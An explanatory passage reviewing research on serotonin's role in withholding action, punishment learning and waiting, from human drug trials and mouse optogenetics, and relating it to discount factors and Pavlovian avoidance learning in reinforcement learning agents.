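If lowering serotonin makes people withhold fewer actions, raising it should make them withhold more. The usual antidepressants are poor tools for testing this because, early in treatment, the extra serotonin makes the cells that release it fire less, and the drugs can also affect dopamine. In *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition*, Colwell, Tagomori and colleagues (2024) instead used a low dose of fenfluramine, an epilepsy drug that makes nerve endings release serotonin directly. For a week, 26 healthy volunteers took the drug and 27 took a placebo.

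One task was a go/no-go test with a 400-millisecond limit for each response. Volunteers had to press a button on 80% of trials and refrain on the rest, while fearful faces, happy faces or scrambled images appeared as distractions. People on fenfluramine correctly held back about 10 percentage points more often, and were no less accurate when they had to press. They were slower to press, by 15 milliseconds with scrambled images and 21 with fearful faces. In a model of how people gather evidence before a decision, those on the drug appeared to start trials with fearful faces already leaning toward not pressing.

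These results support the idea that behavioral inhibition operates in neutral situations and grows stronger when something aversive is present. It may affect response speed more than the ability to stop, because volunteers who pressed more slowly were also better at holding back. With such a short time limit, responding slowly helps people avoid pressing by mistake.

The other task tested whether the drug changed learning from losses. Volunteers chose between two symbols, one of which led to the better outcome 70% of the time and the other 30%. With some pairs they could win money, and with others they could lose it. Fenfluramine did not change choices on the winning pairs, but on the losing pairs people taking it made the better choice about 9 percentage points less often. Colwell and colleagues fitted a learning model with two parameters, the learning rate and an outcome sensitivity that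 scales the size of each win or loss. The learning rate did not differ reliably between the groups, but sensitivity to losses was lower on fenfluramine.

Extra serotonin made people more cautious about acting and less responsive to punishment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that serotonin signals punishment, since a stronger signal should make losses count for more. It also complicates the 2008 model, where the brake depends on how bad a state looks. With the brake at its normal strength of 20, an agent continues through a state worth −0.1 on 13.5% of visits. If losses counted for half as much, the state would look worth −0.05 and the agent would continue on 37% of visits. Doubling the strength of the brake would return this to 13.5%. A drug that both reduces the weight of losses and strengthens the brake could therefore leave the agent's behavior unchanged or shift it either way,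 depending on which effect is larger.

In the running example, halving the agent's sensitivity to losses would raise its estimate of the gamble's value from +0.4 to +0.65. The agent would be slower to press even though it valued pressing more highly.

### The studies pooled

Because these results are mixed, an average over many studies is more informative than any single one. In *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) combined 39 placebo-controlled serotonin studies in healthy volunteers. They reversed the sign of the results from experiments that lowered serotonin, assuming that raising it would have had an equal and opposite effect.

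Each effect is a standardized mean difference, the gap between the drug and placebo averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 means the average person on the drug scores higher than 58% of people on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect.

| Process | Effect of more serotonin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All punishment processes | 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
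| All punishment processes, without outliers | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.54 |
| Learning from or sensitivity to punishment | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.59 |
| Aversive Pavlovian effects, within-subject studies only | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.53 |
| All reward processes | 0.02 | −0.33 to 0.36 |

The overall effect on punishment is not clearly different from zero unless the outliers are removed. That it is clear without them is somewhat reassuring, but it also shows how much the result depends on a few studies. Even an effect of 0.32 is modest, since it puts the average person on the drug above about 63% of people on placebo. A trial with separate drug and placebo groups would need roughly 150 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial with groups as small as those of Colwell and colleagues would detect it about one time in five. With samples this small, contradictory results are likely even if the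 effect is real.

The figure for punishment learning combines learning rate with sensitivity to punishment, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Colwell and colleagues, whose volunteers learned less well from losses. In the few studies that reported the two separately, more serotonin was associated with faster learning from punishment and lower sensitivity to it. Suppose an action always gives a reward of −5, and two agents initially estimate its value at 0. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and full sensitivity lowers its estimate by 0.5 after the first loss and eventually approaches −5. An agent with a learning rate of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.6 lowers its estimate by 0.6 after the first loss but never gets below −3. The second agent therefore looks more responsive to punishment in a short experiment and less responsive in a long one.

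The aversive Pavlovian effect is the most relevant to the 2008 model, because it concerns holding back in response to a prediction of harm. The effect is consistent but comes from only six studies, in which each person took both the drug and the placebo. Mkrtchian and colleagues singled out these studies after a broader analysis had shown no clear effect. That analysis also included studies of separate groups, but it left out three of the six for lack of information. Most of the serotonin studies used tryptophan depletion, which some researchers consider too mild to be informative, but the Pavlovian effect remained when Mkrtchian and colleagues analyzed the depletion studies alone.

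### Serotonin cells and fear in rodents

Recordings from animals are the best evidence that serotonin carries information about punishment, because drugs taken by mouth cannot show what serotonin cells respond to. Badripour and Kim (2026), in *Causal links between serotonin dynamics and cued fear learning*, describe a study in which serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe responded sharply to a footshock during fear conditioning. As a cue repeatedly preceded the shock, the response broadened and began earlier, closer to the cue, as a signal that predicts punishment should. There was also a slower rise in activity between trials, which faded once the cue stopped leading to shocks. However, Mkrtchian and colleagues cite studies in which serotonin cells also fire in response to cues for reward, so these cells are not dedicated to punishment.

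Changing serotonin during such experiments often changes how much animals freeze. A single dose of an antidepressant shortly before training usually increased freezing in later tests. So did stimulating the serotonin cells that connect to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region close to the amygdala. Stimulating those that connect to the basal amygdala increased freezing during training itself. These results are consistent with a brake that responds to predicted harm. But measuring freezing alone cannot show whether a rat expects more harm or is stopped more strongly by the same expectation.

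The direction of serotonin's effect on fear also varies. Three weeks of the antidepressant citalopram before training reduced freezing, but a single dose increased it. Destroying serotonin fibers in the lateral amygdala made rodents more fearful, while destroying them over a wider area badly impaired fear memory. Badripour and Kim argue that theories should describe how serotonin changes from moment to moment, because its average level does not predict behavior well enough.

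### Rewards in mice

The clearest recent evidence of opposition between serotonin and dopamine concerns reward. Cardozo Pinto, Malenka and colleagues at Stanford engineered mice in which they could record and control both systems at once, and published the results online in *Nature* in late 2024. When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine release rose and serotonin release fell in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, according to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*. When the researchers blunted the dopamine response and stimulated the serotonin cells during training, the mice did not learn that a tone and a light predicted sugar water.

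Accounts differ on what happened when only one signal was disturbed. According to The Transmitter, learning was weaker but still took place. Weiler writes in the Stanford article *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning* that restoring either signal by itself was not enough for the mice to learn. Both accounts describe another test, in which mice chose to spend more time in the place where they received a dopamine boost and a serotonin dip together. Disturbing both signals also made mice drink less of the sugar water, so it may have made the reward less attractive and left them with less to learn from.

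In a second study, *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*, Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a likely mechanism. They looked at the two main types of output cell in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. In slices of mouse brain, dopamine excited one type and quieted the other, called D2 cells. Serotonin excited the D2 cells and had no significant effect on the first type. The researchers then disabled one serotonin receptor in the D2 cells of living mice and gave them a small dose of cocaine, which releases both chemicals. These mice developed a stronger preference than normal mice for the place where they had received the drug. Disabling the receptor in the other type of cell made no difference. Serotonin acting on D2 cells seems to limit how rewarding cocaine is.

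This is good evidence that serotonin can weaken reward learning in mice. Neither experiment involved punishment, so the results are not evidence that serotonin stops an action because harm is coming. The two effects are easy to confuse because weaker reward learning can look like caution. For example, if an agent learns the standing gamble with a learning rate of 0.1 for losses but only 0.05 for wins, its estimate settles around −0.09 instead of +0.4. An agent that follows this estimate will refuse the gamble because it has learned too little from its wins, without having learned anything new about the danger.

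It is uncertain how far the opposition between dopamine and serotonin extends. Malenka told The Transmitter that he did not believe his group had found a general principle, and the neuroscientist Ilana Witten pointed out that serotonin's action in another region, the lateral habenula, should promote dopamine activity. *Striatal dopamine and serotonin release operate largely in parallel* tested whether either system controls the other's release. Stimulating dopamine cells in mice left serotonin unchanged in the striatum. Stimulating serotonin cells produced only a small, brief change in dopamine, which a reviewer said might have come from the mice seeing the laser light. These results count against the older idea that serotonin works mainly by suppressing dopamine release, but they do not contradict Cardozo Pinto and colleagues, who located the opposition in the cells that receive both chemicals.

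There is little sign of this effect in people. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013) compared a drug that raises dopamine with one that raises serotonin, and found that their effects differed but were not opposite. Colwell and colleagues saw no change in learning from wins, and the pooled effect on reward is almost exactly zero, though its interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. The mouse result depends on a brief dip in serotonin in one small region when a reward arrives. A drug that raises serotonin throughout the brain for a week, or a drink that lowers it for an afternoon, cannot reproduce that dip.

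## Serotonin, waiting and the discount factor

An animal may also hold still because it is waiting for a reward. Lan and Browning describe how researchers extended the older idea about serotonin and punishment to this case. If serotonin helps an animal withhold actions that would bring harm, it may also help the animal withhold other actions while it waits. In 2002 the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that serotonin sets the brain's discount factor, γ, so that more serotonin makes an animal more patient.

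The same discount factor, γ, applies to delayed harm. If Doya is right, serotonin could make an animal both more willing to wait for food and more wary of harm that comes later.

### One number for patience

Doya's proposal was part of a larger scheme in which chemical signals adjust the settings of the brain's learning system. According to *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from OIST, the Okinawa institute where Doya works, dopamine carries the prediction error, serotonin controls γ, noradrenaline controls how strictly the animal picks the option that looks best, and acetylcholine controls the learning rate.

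No single γ suits every task. A low γ makes an agent impulsive, while a γ very close to 1 makes learning slow. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step should estimate the value of its state at 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. A single surprising reward is small compared with an estimate of 100. The chapter's rule of thumb is γ = 1 − 1/n for a goal about n steps away, so γ should be 0.9 for a goal ten steps away.

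Experiments on rats gave the proposal some early support. Rats with damaged serotonin pathways were less willing than other rats to wait for a larger reward. Depleting serotonin with a drug changed rats' decisions about delay but not about effort, whereas blocking dopamine changed both.

The evidence in people was weaker. Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues tested twelve young men on three days each for *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards* (2007). The men drank an amino acid mixture with no tryptophan, the usual amount, or more than four times the usual amount. Six hours later they lay in a brain scanner and chose between a small drink that usually came soon and one four times as large that usually came later. Each choice brought them one 2.5-second step closer to one of the drinks. A drink of size R that is D steps away has a value of γ^D × R. Someone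 with a γ of 0.6 would accept at most two extra steps for the larger drink, and someone with a γ of 0.99 would accept more than a hundred.

Tanaka and colleagues calculated this value at every moment of the task for six settings of γ, and looked for parts of the striatum whose activity followed each version. With the usual amount of tryptophan, activity in the lower striatum followed the versions with low γ (less patient), and activity in the upper striatum followed those with high γ (more patient). Without tryptophan, only the lower part showed a significant match, for γ between 0.6 and 0.8. With extra tryptophan, only the upper part did, for γ between 0.9 and 0.99. Serotonin might therefore change an animal's patience by shifting control between regions that each have their own γ, rather than by adjusting a single γ for the whole brain.

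But the men's choices did not change with the drink. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that scans can reveal effects too small to alter behavior. That is possible, but with twelve people and six closely related versions of the same signal, the map itself is uncertain. In another task, where people had to keep revising their estimates to earn the most in total, members of the group found that low serotonin made people choose the small reward more often and discount more steeply. *Serotonin depletion induces ‘waiting impulsivity’ on the human four-choice serial reaction time* reports that depletion had no effect on a questionnaire about delayed rewards but made people more impulsive when they had to wait before responding, so being unable to wait may be different from caring less about the future.

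### Mice waiting for food

The best evidence on waiting comes from a study from Doya's laboratory, *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin* (Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2018). It used mice engineered so that a flash of blue light in the dorsal raphe switched their serotonin cells on and yellow light switched them off. A mouse poked its nose into one hole until it heard a tone, then held its nose in a second hole until food arrived. On some trials no food came, and the researchers timed how long the mouse waited before giving up. On half of the trials they switched on the serotonin cells at the start of the wait.

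In the first experiment, Miyazaki and colleagues delivered food either after three seconds or not at all, and they varied how often it came and how much there was.

| Chance of food | Pellets | Average pellets per trial | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 75% | 2 | 1.5 | 7.84 s | 8.89 s |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 6.04 s | 6.19 s |
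| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 6.60 s | 6.85 s |
| 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |

Stimulation lengthened the wait by about 13% when food was likely and made no difference when food was unlikely. When the chance of food was 50%, the slight increase was not statistically significant, but only three mice took those tests, so a small effect remains possible. Larger rewards made the mice wait longer in every case but did not make stimulation more effective. Ordinary mice waited 7.36 seconds under blue light and 7.35 under yellow, so the light itself did not cause the longer waits.

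In the second experiment, food came on 75% of trials and the researchers varied its timing. When it always came after six seconds, stimulation lengthened the wait from 11.00 to 12.23 seconds. When the delay was randomly four, six or eight seconds, the wait rose from 12.26 to 14.48 seconds. With delays of two, six or ten seconds, it rose from 13.51 to 18.05 seconds, or about a third. With a fixed delay of ten seconds, the increase was only 11%, so the larger effect came from the unpredictable timing rather than the longer maximum delay. The researchers did not work blind, and most mice took the timing tests in the same order. However, practice is unlikely to explain the results, because the fixed ten-second test came last.

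### Why discounting does not fit

Under simple discounting, a reward R that comes with probability p after d seconds is worth p × R × γ^d. Raising γ multiplies that value by the same factor whatever p and R are. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 per second makes food three seconds away worth 18% more, whether its probability is 25% or 75%. Three pellets at 25% and one pellet at 75% have the same average value, so a more patient mouse should wait longer for both. Stimulation lengthened the wait only for the single pellet at 75%.

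Discounting fits the timing result even less well. The same rise in γ increases the value of food by 38% when it always comes after six seconds, and by 32% when it comes after two, six or ten seconds. If stimulation worked by raising γ, it should have had a slightly smaller effect when the timing was unpredictable, but it had a much larger one.

A more basic problem is that a theory of the mice's waiting also has to include their uncertainty about whether food would come. In the first experiment, a mouse with perfect timing would have known after three seconds that no food was coming, and no discount factor would make further waiting worthwhile. The mice stayed for about seven seconds, so they must have been unsure whether food might still arrive.

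### Confidence that food is coming

Miyazaki and colleagues therefore proposed that serotonin raises the animal's confidence that the present trial is one with food. In their model, the mouse starts each trial with a prior probability p that food will come, and has a rough idea of when. As time passes without food, it becomes less likely that any is coming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the mouse's confidence after t seconds, where S(t) is the chance that food would arrive later than t on a trial that has it:

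confidence = p × S(t) / (p × S(t) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.75 and the mouse expects food after three seconds, with a standard deviation of two. If no food arrives, its confidence that food is coming falls to 60% at three seconds, 32% at five and 6.4% at seven. Every tenth of a second the mouse decides whether to stay, and it becomes much more likely to leave as its confidence approaches zero.

The model represents serotonin by replacing p with p + p² − p³, which turns 0.75 into 0.89, 0.5 into 0.63 and 0.25 into 0.30. A simplified mouse that always leaves when its confidence falls to 6.4% would then behave as follows.

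| Chance of food | Simplified model, without → with stimulation | Mice, one pellet |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 → 5.0 s | 5.69 → 5.67 s |
| 50% | 6.0 → 6.5 s | 6.04 → 6.19 s |
| 75% | 7.0 → 7.8 s | 6.95 → 7.89 s |

The model matches the data well at 75% and less well at the lower probabilities, where it still predicts some extra waiting. But it reproduces the pattern only because its formula assumes that serotonin raises high probabilities more, so it doesn't explain the probability result. At 75%, the formula multiplies the odds of food by 2.7. If stimulation multiplied the odds by 2.7 at every probability, the simplified mouse would wait an extra 1.2 seconds at 25% and only 0.8 at 75%, the reverse of the observed pattern.

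The model does better with timing. In the simplified version, the extra wait for a given rise in p is proportional to the standard deviation of the expected arrival time and does not depend on the average delay. In Miyazaki and colleagues' example, p rises from 0.75 to 0.95, and the mouse waits an extra 1.4 seconds when the standard deviation is two seconds and 2.8 seconds when it is four. When food could come at almost any time, the mouse has less reason to conclude that it has missed its chance, so a small increase in confidence keeps it waiting much longer. Miyazaki and colleagues admit that several of their assumptions are arbitrary, including that the mouse's expectation of when food will arrive follows a bell curve, when the food actually came at one of three fixed times.

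If this account is right, serotonin is a poor model for a safety brake. The mice held still because they expected food, and the same confidence could just as well make an animal act. In the running example, the formula would raise an agent's estimate of the chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.98 and of the gamble's value from +0.4 to +0.89, so the agent would accept the gamble more readily.

Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues later located the effect more precisely in *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* (2020). They stimulated the ends of the serotonin fibers in three brain regions, with five mice for each. When the delay was fixed, stimulation in the orbitofrontal cortex lengthened waiting almost as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe itself. Stimulation in the medial prefrontal cortex lengthened waiting only when the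 timing was unpredictable. Stimulation had no effect in the nucleus accumbens, where Cardozo Pinto and colleagues found serotonin opposing dopamine. At the most unpredictable timing, mice waited 14.08 seconds with stimulation there and 14.07 without it. Patience and weaker reward learning therefore seem to depend on different targets of the same cells.

Recordings can also test the model, because it requires serotonin to track the probability of reward and not its size. Miyazaki (2024), in *Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode probability rather than value*, reports this pattern in five mice, but Spring and Nautiyal (2024), in *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, link serotonin release in the striatum to value. Both could be right if the cells send different signals to different regions.

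### Waiting or keeping still

A mouse that waits at the food hole has to keep still, so serotonin might lengthen the wait simply by suppressing movement. To test this, *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions*, also from Doya's laboratory, compared the waiting task with one in which mice had to press a lever 8, 16, 32 or 64 times for a pellet. On some trials no number of presses earned a pellet, and the researchers recorded when the mouse gave up. Serotonin should prolong both pressing and waiting if it raises the value of delayed rewards, but only waiting if it suppresses action.

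Activating serotonin cells in eight mice made them wait longer but did not make them press longer or more often. A closer analysis that accounted for changes within and between sessions found that activation reduced the number and speed of presses. Silencing the cells in other mice shortened their waits but did not change how much they pressed. These results favor the explanation that serotonin inhibits action over the explanation that it increases patience in general. The comparison is imperfect because mice tolerated longer delays when they could press than when they had to wait, and pressing may have been rewarding in itself.

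Other experiments count against simple inhibition. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021), in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, point out that stimulation did not slow mice down on their way to the food hole, or keep their noses in the hole when they were not waiting for a reward. In a foraging task, it made mice poke more often. It also increased movement in mice hanging by the tail but reduced movement in mice exploring an open space. The effect of serotonin on movement evidently depends on what the animal is doing.

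A mouse might also wait longer if serotonin made time seem to pass more slowly. Miyazaki and colleagues reject this explanation because stimulation early in the wait made no difference in a previous experiment. *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception*, a review, finds that more serotonin tends to speed up a person's internal clock over short intervals. A faster clock should make people give up sooner.

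In people, a drug that raises serotonin appears to increase persistence. Lempert, Zaneski and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of dopamine and serotonin on persistence for delayed rewards in humans*, gave 42 young adults the antidepressant escitalopram, the dopamine-raising drug L-dopa and a placebo on different occasions. The volunteers decided how long to keep waiting for rewards that would arrive at an uncertain time, similar to the condition in which stimulation had the most effect in mice. They waited longer on escitalopram, but this result depends on a statistical adjustment for anxiety and treatment order. L-dopa had no effect in the main analysis.

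Escitalopram may have other effects that look like patience. *Increased serotonin could ramp up motivation by lowering the perceived cost* (Dolan, 2017) reports on a trial with 58 volunteers in which the drug made effort seem less burdensome. Lempert and colleagues treat persistence as a comparison between the benefit of waiting and the benefit of whatever else the person could be doing. On this view, a person who stops waiting may value the delayed reward as much as before but have found something better to do.

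*Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy* (Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. In this brain-scanning experiment, 27 people received a series of offers worth 5, 10 or 50 points. Taking a reward used up time and made them miss the next opportunity, so a 10-point reward was worth taking only when most offers were poor. People did take it more often in those periods. Activity in the dorsal raphe changed when they switched between taking and refusing the same reward, but activity in the other brainstem and forebrain nuclei examined did not. The scanner cannot distinguish serotonin cells from the many other cells in the nucleus, so the link to serotonin is indirect.

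Doya has since broadened the original theory. Doya and colleagues concede that the waiting results are hard to explain with average discounted reward, and suggest that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with plenty of both can learn gradually, plan further ahead and avoid risky choices, while one with little time has to act quickly and take risks. The broader theory would again link patience and caution, but so loosely that few experiments could count against it, and Doya and colleagues acknowledge that many observations don't fit.

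### Expected reward and its rate of change

These theories of serotonin's role are based mostly on experiments that raise or lower it. Emerson Harkin and colleagues at the University of Ottawa started from the activity of serotonin neurons. *Serotonin predictively encodes value* (Harkin, Grossman and colleagues, 2023) proposed that these neurons encode the value of the animal's present state, combined with that value's rate of change. The theory appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*. In this theory, γ is used to calculate the value that the neurons encode, and serotonin doesn't set γ.

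The rate of change comes from a property of the cells called adaptation: after a period of firing, they respond less to the same input. If v is the current value, u is a running average of the cell's recent activity and A is the strength of adaptation, the firing rate is:

firing rate = (1 + A)v − Au, or zero if this is negative

Suppose A is 1 and both v and u start at 1, so the cell fires at 1. A cue that promises food raises v to 2, and firing jumps to 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, then settles at 2 as u catches up. Once the animal has eaten and v returns to 1, firing drops to zero and then recovers. The cell thus shows a burst and a dip, although the value only stepped up and down.

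The same rule explains why cells that encode value should respond to punishment. If a coming shock lowers v from 1 to 0.5 for long enough, u also falls to 0.5. When the shock ends and v returns to 1, firing jumps to 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, a burst above its starting level that marks relief. Harkin and colleagues cite evidence that serotonin neurons do respond at the end of a punishment instead of at the beginning, and that cells with larger responses to reward tend to have larger responses to punishment. In earlier recordings from mice, their model also predicted firing much better than rival theories based on reward, surprise or uncertainty. They add that this code saves energy because it needs lower firing rates than encoding value directly would.

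The theory does not easily explain the fear-conditioning recordings that Badripour and Kim describe, in which the response to a shock began earlier, closer to the warning cue, as training went on. Under the theory, a warning should lower value and therefore the firing rate. Doya and colleagues describe a finding that may resolve this. Serotonin cells that connect to the orbitofrontal cortex become less active when something unpleasant happens, while those that connect to the central amygdala become more active. Harkin's theory may therefore hold for the first group but not the second.

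It is also uncertain whether animals use the signal to decide what to do. In *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, Harkin's former colleagues in Ottawa examined single cells during the pauses between trials. The cells' activity followed the average reward over about 100 trials, or 10 to 20 minutes. The mice's licking in anticipation of water mostly followed much more recent rewards, and thirst explained the slower changes in licking better than value did. Reviewers noted that only a small number of cells clearly encoded value. An animal could use a signal averaged over so many trials to judge whether its surroundings are generally good, but the signal would change too slowly to stop the animal before a particular danger.

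### The discount factor and caution

Engineers can set the discount factor γ directly in an artificial agent, whatever serotonin does in animals. Whether a higher γ makes the agent more cautious depends on which outcomes are delayed. The table gives the value of three versions of the standing gamble. The second version uses a harm of −12 because a delayed harm of −5 would never outweigh the immediate gain.

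| Gamble (gain with probability 0.9, harm with 0.1) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 after ten steps, harm of −5 at once | −0.19 (refuse) | +0.31 (accept) |
| Gain of 1 at once, harm of −12 after ten steps | +0.48 (accept) | −0.19 (refuse) |
| Gain of 1 and harm of −5, both after ten steps | +0.14 (accept) | +0.36 (accept) |

A patient agent, meaning one with a high discount factor γ, accepts an immediate risk for a distant gain and refuses an immediate gain that carries a distant risk. When gain and harm arrive together, γ changes the size of the gamble's value but never its sign. The gamble with the immediate risk becomes acceptable once γ exceeds 0.943, and the one with the distant risk becomes unacceptable above 0.972, so an agent with a γ of 0.95 takes both. Raising γ to make an agent careful about long-term damage may also make it more willing to take immediate risks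 for later gains.

The rule of thumb γ = 1 − 1/n can also make the agent discount delayed harm too heavily. For a ten-step task it gives 0.9, the setting at which the agent accepts the second gamble. A harm ten steps away then keeps only 35% of its weight, so the agent treats −12 as about −4.2. Keeping 90% of the weight would require a γ of about 0.99, but the longer horizon would slow learning.

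### Discounting as a chance of survival

One justification for discounting future harm is that the agent may not be there to suffer it. If 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the agent stops running, its average lifetime is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when γ is 0.99. An animal facing such odds gains little from avoiding dangers far in the future. The argument fails if the harm falls on someone else, since a delayed injury to a bystander happens whether or not the agent is still running. It also fails if the engineer chose γ to make training stable and the agent is in no danger of stopping.

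A constant γ also treats the danger as the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the loss in the standing gamble gives a reward of −5 and also destroys the agent, which would otherwise earn 0.5 at every later step. With a γ of 0.8, those future rewards are worth 2, and a 10% chance of losing them lowers the gamble's value by 0.2, to +0.2. With a γ of 0.9, they are worth 4.5 and the gamble is worth −0.05. With a γ of 0.99, they are worth 49.5 and the gamble is worth −4.55. Here a higher γ produces strong caution because the agent could lose all its future rewards. But the agent must also learn that this particular action can destroy it, and a high γ alone doesn't provide that knowledge.

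The chance of survival is often unknown. If an agent considers many possible levels of danger, with low levels more likely than high ones, its average chance of surviving t steps can take the form 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average danger per step. Weighting future outcomes by this chance gives hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly than under any constant γ. With k = 0.1, a harm 100 steps away keeps 9% of its weight. Under constant discounting with the same average danger, it would keep less than 0.01%.

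In 2019 Fedus and colleagues showed how a learning agent can discount hyperbolically. Standard learning rules need a constant γ, so their agent learns values for many settings of γ at once and combines them. This works because the average of γ^t over γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + t). Learning several horizons together also often improved the agent's scores on Atari games.

Hyperbolic discounting still gives weight to distant harm, but it can make an agent abandon its own cautious plans. Suppose k is 0.1 and the agent faces the second gamble, with an immediate gain and a harm of −12 ten steps later. Thirty steps beforehand, the expected gain is worth 0.9/4 = 0.225 and the expected harm 1.2/5 = 0.24, so the agent plans to refuse. When it has to choose, the gain is worth 0.9 and the harm 1.2/2 = 0.6, so it accepts. An agent with a constant γ never reverses itself like this, and neither does one that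 treats its survival so far as evidence of how dangerous the world is. After thirty safe steps, the latter agent lowers its estimate of the danger and concludes that it will probably survive until the harm arrives. It then gives the harm 80% of its full weight, values the gamble at 0.9 − 0.96 = −0.06 and refuses, as planned.

### Short horizons and mistaken models

Engineers sometimes lower γ because they don't trust the agent's predictions. If an agent's model overestimates the reward at every step by 0.1, the total error is 1 with a γ of 0.9 and 10 with a γ of 0.99. In 2015 Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent whose model is learned from limited data can get better long-term results by planning with a lower γ than the one used to judge it. A longer horizon gives the agent more ways to find a plan that looks good only because of errors in the model. As the agent gathers more data, the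 best γ for planning rises.

A short horizon protects against false predictions of distant reward. In the first gamble, an agent with a γ of 0.9 refuses to risk an immediate loss for a gain ten steps away, which is sensible if the gain may exist only in its model. However, the short horizon does not protect against real harm ten steps away. It makes the agent accept the second gamble even if its model correctly predicts the −12.

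Hu and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for agents that learn from a fixed set of past data, lowering γ also works as a form of pessimism. Planning with a γ of 0.9 instead of 0.99 amounts to assuming a 9% chance at each step that the worst possible future follows. Because this assumed chance is the same whatever the agent does, the agent has less reason to give up a reward now to avoid harm later, and is more willing to take the second gamble. To make the agent careful, the pessimism would have to be stronger for the actions it knows least about.

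## Pavlovian avoidance learning, a fear signal added to a learning agent

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes Pavlovian avoidance learning, a form of caution that, unlike a lower discount factor, changes with experience. The method gives a reinforcement learning agent a second learner that tracks only punishment and pushes the agent to withdraw. This learner has more influence when recent outcomes have been surprising. The idea comes directly from Pavlovian fear in animals, which the paper associates with the amygdala rather than serotonin.

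### Two learners and a weight

The first learner is instrumental. It estimates Q, the value of each action in each state, from gains and pain combined. Its prediction error, δ, follows the usual formula and uses the value of the best available action as the value of the next state.

The second learner ignores gains. It receives only the size of the punishment, p, which is 5 when the reward is −5 and 0 when the reward is positive. From this it learns a punishment value, Vp, for each state:

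Vp(current) ← Vp(current) + α(p + γVp(next) − Vp(current))

Vp is the total discounted punishment the agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps behaving as it does now. It is a value of the state rather than of any action, just as the light in conditioned suppression predicts a shock whatever the animal does.

The agent scores its possible actions with a weight, ω, between 0 and 1:

score of withdrawing = (1 − ω) × Q(withdraw) + ω × Vp

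score of any other action = (1 − ω) × Q(action)

The agent then favors the action with the highest score, with some randomness that shrinks during training. A high punishment value always raises the score of withdrawing, even where withdrawing causes the pain, so withdrawing is a reflex in the sense of the first section. In a maze, someone has to decide which moves count as withdrawing. Mahajan and colleagues first trained an agent in the same maze, from random starting points and with punishments only, and used the moves it learned as the reflex.

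The weight ω can be fixed or flexible. The flexible version depends on Ω, a running average of the size of past prediction errors, whether they were good or bad:

Ω ← (1 − αΩ × α)Ω + αΩ × α × |δ|

ω = κΩ, or 1 if κΩ is larger than 1

Psychologists call Ω associability, and in fear-learning experiments it correlates with skin conductance and amygdala activity. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, sets the learning rate α to 0.1, αΩ to 0.6 and κ to 6.5 for the main maze, so each new error has a weight of 6% in the average. An agent that has met no recent surprises has an ω near zero and follows its instrumental values. If its errors average more than about 0.15, ω reaches 1 and those values no longer affect its choices.

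### Mazes with painful squares

In the main test, the agent started in one corner of a grid and had to reach a goal worth +1 in the opposite corner. Some squares on the way gave a reward of −0.1, and one move in ten slipped sideways. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, repeated this ten times, and measured the total pain and total number of steps.

With a fixed weight of 0.1 or 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than a purely instrumental agent but took more steps. With a weight of 0.9, it did badly on both measures. Episodes ended only at the goal, and this agent took so long to get there that its pain kept adding up. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight was high early in training and settled at 0.42. The random slips kept producing prediction errors however well the agent knew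 the maze, so the weight never fell to zero.

A fixed weight also made the agent slow to adapt. When the experimenters moved the goal to another corner halfway through training, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept to its old habits. In another maze, which imitated chronic pain, the agent could also choose to stay still. Agents with a fixed fear weight often stayed in a painful place and failed to reach the goal, although moving would have ended the pain. The flexible agent overcame this tendency. Mahajan and colleagues compare the fixed-weight agents' failure to an experiment in which a quarter of rats did not learn to escape a signaled shock because they froze.

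A maze with three routes, each with a different amount of pain, shows how too much fear can increase harm. Raising the fixed weight to as much as 0.7 reduced total pain. At higher weights, the agent kept to pain-free squares while searching for the goal, which took so long that it slipped onto painful squares more often. As in the chronic pain maze, withdrawing was a poor default because it didn't end the agent's exposure to danger.

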